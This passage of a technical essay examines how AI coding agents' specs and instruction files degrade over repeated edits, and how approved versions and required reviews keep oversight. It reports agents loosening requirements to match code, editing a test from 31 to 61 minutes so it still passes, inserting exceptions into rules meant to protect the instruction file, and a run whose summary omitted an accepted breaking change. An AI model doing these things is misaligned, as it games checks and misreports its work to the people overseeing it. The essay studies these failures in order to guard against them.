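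A reviewer of session 5 sees one short exception, with a sensible reason, added to a list that already has four. The same exception would probably have met more resistance if it had come first, when the rule still covered everything. Checking the code against the file reveals no mismatch in any of the five sessions.

In session 6, a developer asks the agent to shorten the file. The agent replaces the rule and its five exceptions with "Endpoints that handle private data require authentication." This edit removes the reasons for the exceptions and leaves every later agent to decide which data are private, although the new wording reads like a tidier version of the same policy.

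### How small edits add up

One can make this precise by defining a distance between two versions of the rule. Let d(v, w) be the number of endpoints that one version leaves open and the other protects. Call the original version v0 and the version after n edits vn. If no single edit moves the rule by more than e, then:

```
d(v0, vn) ≤ d(v0, v1) + d(v1, v2) + ... + d(vn-1, vn) ≤ n × e
```

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, which applies because the direct distance between two versions can't be greater than the length of a route through other versions. The second holds because the sum has n terms, each at most e.

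In the first five sessions, e is 1 and n is 5, and the total distance is 5, the most the formula allows. A check that compares each version only with the previous one and accepts any edit affecting a single endpoint would accept all five edits. After 24 such edits, it could accept a rule that protects nothing. Comparing the latest version with the original shows the whole distance, although it also flags `/login`, which is fine.

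The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual distance can be much smaller because edits can cancel out. If each edit were equally likely to open or close an endpoint, the typical distance would grow with the square root of n, to about 10 after 100 edits instead of 100. But edits that change a requirement to match the code are unlikely to be random in this way, because an agent has a reason to loosen a rule that blocks its task and rarely has a reason to tighten one that doesn't.

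How one measures e also matters. The number of changed words is a poor guide, since replacing "all" with "most" changes one word and could exempt any number of endpoints from the rule. Counting endpoints works here because a program can list them. Nobody has a comparable measure for "Error messages should help the user", so a model judge would have to estimate how much each edit changed that rule, and such judges make errors.

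### Context collapse

Summarising can also destroy most of a file in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model keeps notes on what works and rewrites them in full after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

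The researchers call this context collapse. It is a single case with one method, chosen to motivate a method of their own, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. Collapse is easy to detect, because a program that compares each version with the last would flag the loss of more than 99% of the text. The same program would not have flagged the five exceptions.

Real instruction files go through something similar when somebody rewrites them wholesale. Chakrabarti took 11 such rewrites from public repositories and tested what they did to an agent's work. The test used 680 pairs of a task and an instruction that applied to it, and two model judges decided whether the result satisfied the instruction. He also had a model prune the old files, once with comments giving the reasons for the instructions, which another model had reconstructed from the project's history, and once without them:

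| Instruction file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| after the rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The rewrites removed three quarters of the text and lowered performance by four to five percentage points. The model without comments removed only 6% and did about equally badly, while the model with comments removed more and did better. If this holds up, the damage depends much more on which lines are removed than on how much text is removed. But the evidence is limited to a single run on 11 repositories, and people wrote some of the rewrites, so the result isn't specifically about agents.

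In Chakrabarti's simulated projects, where only models maintained the list of instructions, the models made 0.41 unrequested wholesale rewrites per project without comments and 0.14 with them. More capable models didn't keep better lists. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference list, Claude Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times and Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times.

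Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a method that avoids full rewrites by storing the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model extracts lessons from the agent's work, another turns them into a few new items, and an ordinary program merges these into the list. No single update can wipe out the rest of the notes. In their tests, the method outperformed Dynamic Cheatsheet and other methods.

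This only partly solves the problem for a file of requirements, because the five exceptions to the authentication rule were also small, separate additions. The counts could even make the problem worse, since a requirement often makes a task harder. An agent whose request fails because it isn't logged in could record the authentication rule as harmful, even though the rule worked as intended. The lists may also grow. When Chakrabarti adapted the method to binding instructions, the lists ended up 29.9% longer than the reference on coding conventions and 95.7% longer on requests from real users.

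### Memory that agents rewrite themselves

Anthropic's memory tools let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations, according to *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose context keeps growing.

The best experiment on files that agents edit comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote itself lessons from the correct solutions. When it drew the lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 repetitions. When it instead updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% after ten rounds.

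Both versions had the same correct solutions to learn from, so the difference must come from how the model updated its notes. The researchers suggest that early mistakes become the starting point for later rewrites. A model can recover a lost detail by summarising the original solutions again, but it may have no trace of that detail if it only revises its previous summary.

A repetition with 33 puzzles gave a less dramatic result. Average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first pass and 38.5% after the tenth. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which inflates the 58.5% figure but not the drop from the first pass to the tenth.

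They also let a general coding agent manage its memory as it liked, including revising and deleting entries, with four different models:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. The paper concludes that every model ended at or below its starting level, but in its own figures Sonnet is still eight points above. Part of the decline is expected, since the highest of several measurements is usually a lucky one. Even so, two of the four models ended ten points below their scores with no memory.

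One cause the researchers identified was that the model kept a lesson but dropped the conditions under which it applied. This is particularly relevant to instruction files. If a file says "In `src/legacy/`, don't convert `print` to logging," a summary that leaves out the folder turns a narrow exception into a rule for the whole project. More than half of the repositories in which Zarzycki found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md have at least one rule with an exception that could be lost this way.

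Distortion can also make a rule stricter. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user's mild preference grows stronger each time a model summarises it, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. A developer who once mentioned liking short functions could end up with an agent that splits every function in the project.

It is unclear how far the puzzle results apply to specs and instruction files. They concern lessons about how to solve a task, and a bad lesson shows up as a wrong answer. But if a summary of a spec drops the requirement that sessions expire, nothing fails unless a test still covers it. Repeated rewriting might damage a short list of rules less than it damages notes on puzzles, but the damage would be harder to notice.

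### How often agents weaken requirements

There is much less evidence on edits that weaken a requirement to fit the code. The closest data come from Agarwal and colleagues, who collected 5,979 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before a merge) that modified specs. Of these, 81.2% also modified code. Most of this is surely ordinary work, since a new feature and its spec belong together, but it means reviewers usually see the spec and the code change at the same time.

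GitHub records little human review of spec files. In the narrower sample of active projects, 98.3% of the spec files with a recorded history have a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specs. The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those files have only one commit and so would normally have one author. People may also discuss specs in meetings or chats that leave no record on GitHub.

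None of these studies measures how often an agent weakens a requirement. Zarzycki counts signed commits to instruction files but doesn't classify what they changed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues have a label for revised instructions, but it covers any change of wording, scope or constraints, so a stricter rule counts the same as a looser one. They also don't separate edits by agents from edits by people. Agarwal and colleagues leave the measurement to future work and suggest starting with pull requests that modify both specs and code.

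Such a study would be laborious because people would have to decide, for each revised requirement, whether the new version demands less than the old one, and then search for a decision that authorised the change. Even with six fairly simple labels, two of Chatlatanagulchai's co-workers disagreed on 34 of the 100 commits. And if the search finds no decision, somebody may still have made one without recording it.

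Tests raise the same problem, because an agent that can edit a test can make it pass without fixing the code. The test for the first acceptance criterion would accept a 60-minute timeout after this edit:

```diff
 test("31 idle minutes lead to the login page", () => {
   const app = loggedInApp();
-  app.wait(31);
+  app.wait(61);
```

The test's name still refers to 31 minutes, so a list of passing tests would look the same as before. Xu and Wu guarded against this in their experiment by restoring the projects' original tests.

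Some developers expect such edits. Of the 2,586 instruction files in which Zarzycki's model detected rules on writing tests, 4.9% prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests, and 8.1% prohibit trivial tests. Anthropic's team reportedly chose JSON for its feature list because models were less likely to overwrite it, which suggests that the engineers had seen models overwrite other formats. This is indirect evidence that agents make such edits, and it doesn't show how often.

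### Rules about the instruction files themselves

Many projects have rules for the instruction files as well as for the code. Zarzycki estimates that 52.7% of the repositories with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md have at least one rule that governs these files. A second classification, by subject, gives 44.3%, but this figure is less certain because Zarzycki and the models chose the same subject for only 32 to 37% of the 60 statements in the human review.

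A rule about the instruction file can grant agents the right to edit it ("Update this file whenever you move a folder") or restrict that right ("Don't change this file without asking"). Both kinds count towards the 52.7%, so the figure doesn't show that half of these projects protect their files from agents. Zarzycki doesn't report what the rules require. The census breaks down the content of rules for only four subjects: pull-request descriptions, commit messages, test writing and code review. Its annotations are public, so somebody could separate the two groups without collecting the files again.

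Zarzycki found no sign that projects that rely heavily on agents restrict them more. Projects with a larger share of signed commits had slightly fewer rules about the agent's behaviour and fewer prohibitions, by about 2% for each standard deviation. There was no clear difference in rules on when the agent must ask for permission. Perhaps developers who trust agents write fewer restrictions and also let them do more of the work.

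A rule against editing a file has a weakness if it is written in that same file. Nothing enforces the file's text, so an agent that can edit AGENTS.md can also add an exception to the rule.

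## Approved versions and deciding which side is wrong

To protect AGENTS.md from an agent's edits, a team has to keep the protection somewhere the agent can't write. The same place can hold an approved version of a file, which is the text a person last accepted. A check can then compare the current file and the code with the approved version as well as with each other.

### Comparing three values

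For session expiry, the three values can agree or differ in only five ways:

| Approved | Current file | Code | What it suggests | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | nothing has changed | whether the developer really wants 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | the code has moved away from the spec | whether the agent made a mistake, or the team decided on 60 and forgot the spec |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | file and code have both changed since the approval | whether a person decided on 60, or somebody edited the file to fit the code |
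| 30 | 60 | 30 | only the file has changed | whether 60 is a planned change or a bad edit |
| 30 | 45 | 60 | at least two changes that don't match | which of the three values, if any, the team wants now |

The main reason to keep an approved version is to catch the case in the third row, which a check that compares only the file with the code would miss.

For 30/30/60, the approved version adds no information, because nobody has edited the spec file. The pattern fits implementation drift and spec decay equally well. A developer can look up the commit that introduced 60. If that commit was meant to add profile pictures, the new timeout was probably a mistake. If it was meant to address complaints from users who kept losing their sessions, the team probably forgot to update the spec. An agent that has Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions would keep using 60 without asking.

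Sharma argues that when a check blocks an agent, either the agent's action was wrong or the instructions need an update, and that both outcomes improve the repository. They improve it only if the developer correctly identifies which one was wrong. If she habitually updates the instructions whenever a check fails, she will change 30/30/60 to 30/60/60 even though nobody decided on 60.

A program can find every difference between the approved version and the current file, since both are text, but it can't determine which differences matter. In Grabowski's number-guessing project, a model shortened one spec from 55 lines to 50 and kept every promised operation, and the program still classified the edit as a breaking change.

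### Pinning a commit

The cheapest way to keep an approved version is to write down the commit that contains it. This command lists every change to the session spec since then:

```
git diff 4f2c91e HEAD -- specs/session.md
```

`4f2c91e` is the start of the commit's hash, a fingerprint that Git computes from the content. If anybody alters the old text, the hash no longer matches. However, corrected typos also show up as changes, and somebody has to pin a new commit after every approved edit.

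If the team stores the hash in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change the spec and the hash together. The continuous integration service's settings are a better place for the hash, provided the agent can't access them.

Grabowski's program stores the accepted text of every spec instead of a hash. A person who rejects an agent's change to an important promise gives a reason. The program then blocks further merges and shows the agent that reason until the agent restores the text or changes it in some other way. This is more useful than a bare failure because the agent gets an explanation for keeping the old text. The program keeps its records in a project folder, so a team would have to make sure agents can't write there.

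### Requiring a reviewer for named files

On GitHub, a team can require approvals from particular people before anyone merges a change to particular files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a rule that takes a list of file patterns, a team and a number of approvals. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) includes the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. A team could protect `specs/` and AGENTS.md in the same way. The rule supplements CODEOWNERS, an older file that lists the teams or individuals responsible for particular files.

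An approval means little if the agent or a hurried colleague can dismiss an objecting reviewer's review. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that allows only chosen users, teams and apps to dismiss reviews. Including apps deserves some care, since a coding agent may itself run as one.

A branch can also require signed commits, so that contributors and bots can push only commits with a verified signature, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. A signature shows whose key signed the commit, not who decided on its content. If the agent works on the developer's machine and signs with her key, its commits look like hers.

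These rules apply only to the protected branch, usually the main one. On its own branch, the agent can still change 30 to 60 in the spec and then check its code against 60 for the rest of the session. A conformance check should therefore read both the spec and the tests from the protected branch.

Sharma recommends treating AGENTS.md as strictly as the files in `.github/workflows/`, which define the jobs that GitHub runs automatically. This seems right for rules, but for descriptions it means that an agent that moves `session.ts` has to wait for a reviewer to approve the new path. A team could keep descriptions in a separate file that agents may edit freely, since a program can verify most of those edits.

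### Writing proposed changes in a separate file

OpenSpec offers another way to keep an approved version, by storing the lasting spec and proposed changes in separate folders. In an example from OpenSpec's *Concepts*, the lasting spec requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes. The folder for a change contains a proposal with the reasons and a modified requirement of 15 minutes, with the note "(Previously: 30 minutes)". When the agent archives the change, the modified requirement replaces the old one.

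This handles the case in the fourth row of the table. While the folder is open, everybody can see that 15 is a plan, so a check doesn't need to report that the code still has 30. Two changes can also proceed at the same time without conflicting, as long as they modify different requirements.

OpenSpec presents the separate file as a way to see exactly what is changing, but its own example shows how a change can be missed. In the lasting spec, an idle session becomes invalid and the user has to log in again. The modified version leaves out the second part, so archiving it would delete the requirement to log in again, even though the note mentions only the change in the number of minutes. The example was probably just shortened, but an agent could leave out a line in the same way. Reviewers should therefore see a program-generated diff of the old and modified requirements as well as the proposal.

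OpenSpec doesn't require approval, and its folder structure doesn't prevent an agent from editing a lasting spec directly. A team that wants the lasting specs to serve as approved versions could require a reviewer's approval for changes to `openspec/specs/`.

### Letting the agent write only its progress

Some files have to contain both text that the agent shouldn't change and fields that it must. In Anthropic's feature list, for example, the agent sets `passes` to `true` but should leave the description and steps alone. GitHub's reviewer rule applies to whole files, so it can't make this distinction. A few lines of Python can:

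```python
def criteria(features):
    return [{k: v for k, v in f.items() if k != "passes"}
            for f in features]

if criteria(current) != criteria(approved):
    print("The criteria have changed, not just the marks.")
```

The program ignores the marks and reports any change to the rest, including the removal of a feature. It doesn't check whether the marks are accurate, so it misses an incorrect `true`. Grabowski's specs similarly pair the promises with a status field that the agent may change without approval.

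In the design of that tool, Grabowski proposes as a general principle that a change needs more approval the further it reaches and the harder it is to undo. An agent may reorganise the inside of a component by itself, but a person has to approve a change to a promise that others rely on. This saves reviewers a lot of reading. However, the program automatically accepts changes to acceptance criteria, as the earlier example of 31 and 61 minutes showed. A team for which the timeout is a security requirement should put the 30 minutes among the promises and mark the component as protected, so that every change to them goes to a person.

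### Recording who decided, and why

None of these methods shows whether anybody decided on 60. Only a written record of the decision can show that, and the existing records often don't help. Agarwal and colleagues observe that agents drafted most of the archived change records, which describe what changed but not why.

In Grabowski's program, an agent that needs a decision above its authority files a request with the proposed wording and the reason. Filing the request doesn't give the agent permission. A person who rejects it can have the decision recorded so that agents don't ask again. Anyone can request a waiver for a temporary exception, but only a person can grant one, and it must have a named owner and an expiry date. An expired waiver blocks merges until somebody renews it or fixes the problem. The open export page in the earlier authentication example would have been a good candidate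 for a waiver, because somebody would have had to take responsibility for it by name and the question would have come up again a few months later.

A log takes time to write, and people skip it when they are busy. An agent can write the entry instead, but its account is easier to trust if it links to something the person wrote, such as a ticket or a message. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools draft spec updates from tickets, prompts and code changes, and that a person confirm them.

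### Whether people read what they approve

All of this relies on people who read the text before they approve it. The study's coding of its interviews suggests that many don't:

| How they review specs | Tool users (13) | Tool makers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| in full | 3 | 4 |
| partially | 6 | 1 |
| mainly through agents | 4 | 1 |
| no answer coded | 0 | 2 |

Ten of the 13 tool users read specs only partially or leave the review mostly to agents. Some participants only skimmed the document before approving it, even in workflows where a person has to approve every phase. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people review specs together. The sample is small, but developers who volunteer for a study of specs are probably more careful readers than most.

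The public repositories contain few signs that anyone besides the author read the specs. A single author wrote 98.3% of the spec files with a recorded history, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specs. In 63% of the 266 repositories, only one person has ever changed a spec. In 210 of the 266, nobody, not even a bot, has left an inline comment on one. People wrote 545 inline comments, but most were replies in threads that someone else had opened. The 112 that started a new thread come from 31 repositories.

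These figures are only indirect evidence of how much people review. A careful reviewer may also approve a spec without leaving an inline comment, and some teams commit specs directly to a branch, where GitHub has no review to record. Still, the figures show that we can't assume a spec in a repository has had a second human reader.

Requiring a reviewer is a problem for a developer who works alone, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. She can get around this by giving the agent its own account, so that the agent opens the pull request and she approves it.

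Reading only part of a spec isn't necessarily careless. One tool maker in the study pointed out that the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria express what people want, while the rest is mostly context for the agent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that tools present the parts about what to build first, and show changes to acceptance criteria separately, as a comparison of old and new:

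```diff
- GIVEN a user idle for 31 minutes
+ GIVEN a user idle for 61 minutes
  WHEN she requests a page
  THEN the system shows the login page
```

This is much easier to review than the whole document, because half of the Spec Kit specs in the sample have more than about 1,290 words. But the comparison should also include the requirements and definitions, since an agent can weaken Requirement 3 by redefining "activity". The researchers haven't tested whether such a display helps people notice bad changes, but they cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on an AI system when they had to do something before accepting its output. A tool could require the reviewer to enter who decided on 60 before the approve button works.

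### When the approved version is wrong

A serious objection to approved versions is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen the software. Some participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues started with only a vague idea and built a prototype to find out. One said that the more you create, "the better you'll become at knowing what you want to create". Several let the spec change throughout the implementation. OpenSpec gives the same reason for not having fixed phases: an approach that looked good at the start may not work with the existing code.

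Suppose the developer approves a 30-minute session timeout in October. In November she tries the application, gets logged out in the middle of a long report, and realises that 60 minutes would be better. If the agent changes the code to 60, as she would want, the check reports drift from the approved version, but if it leaves the code at 30 to pass the check, users go on losing their reports. Stricter protection of the approved version keeps the outdated timeout in place for longer.

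The answer is to make the approved version easy to replace but impossible to replace unnoticed. Every amendment then creates a new version and leaves the old one in the history:

```
Requirement 3, version 2
Was:      30 minutes without activity
Now:      60 minutes without activity
Reason:   users lose reports they are still writing
Decided:  Maria, 12 November (ticket 418)
```

The agent can draft all of this, and Maria only has to confirm it. Once she does, 30/60/60 becomes 60/60/60 and the check passes. Version numbers also make old results easier to interpret. A page that still uses 30 minutes conforms to version 1 but not version 2, so it was correct when written and only needs an update.

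Amendments needn't hold up the agent either. When nobody is present, Grabowski's program lets the agent act on its proposed amendment and asks the person afterwards. This loses no time if she agrees, but if she doesn't, the agent has to undo whatever it built on the proposal. Grabowski considered making agents ask before they write the code, but decided against it because the person would then set the pace of the whole run. Three of the later runs ended with two, nine and six items waiting for a person, which is few enough to read properly, though the paper's example project is tiny.

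The list of waiting items has to be complete, but it is not always. In one unsupervised run, a model accepted a breaking change in the person's place, as the settings allowed, but the closing summary left it out. A later check found the decision in the program's records, and Grabowski has since corrected the summary.

Versioning amendments doesn't help when the developer has changed her mind and told nobody, or when she approved 30 without noticing that she wanted 15. In both cases the check reports 30/30/30 and shows no mismatch. Versioning also doesn't stop small amendments from adding up, so the latest version still needs an occasional comparison with the first.

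It is also unknown how often people would approve a bad amendment. Neither Grabowski nor Agarwal and colleagues measured this. A team could estimate its own rate by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong amendment to the list, such as a change from 30 minutes to 600 with a plausible reason, and counting how many get approved. It would have to keep these amendments out of the main branch.
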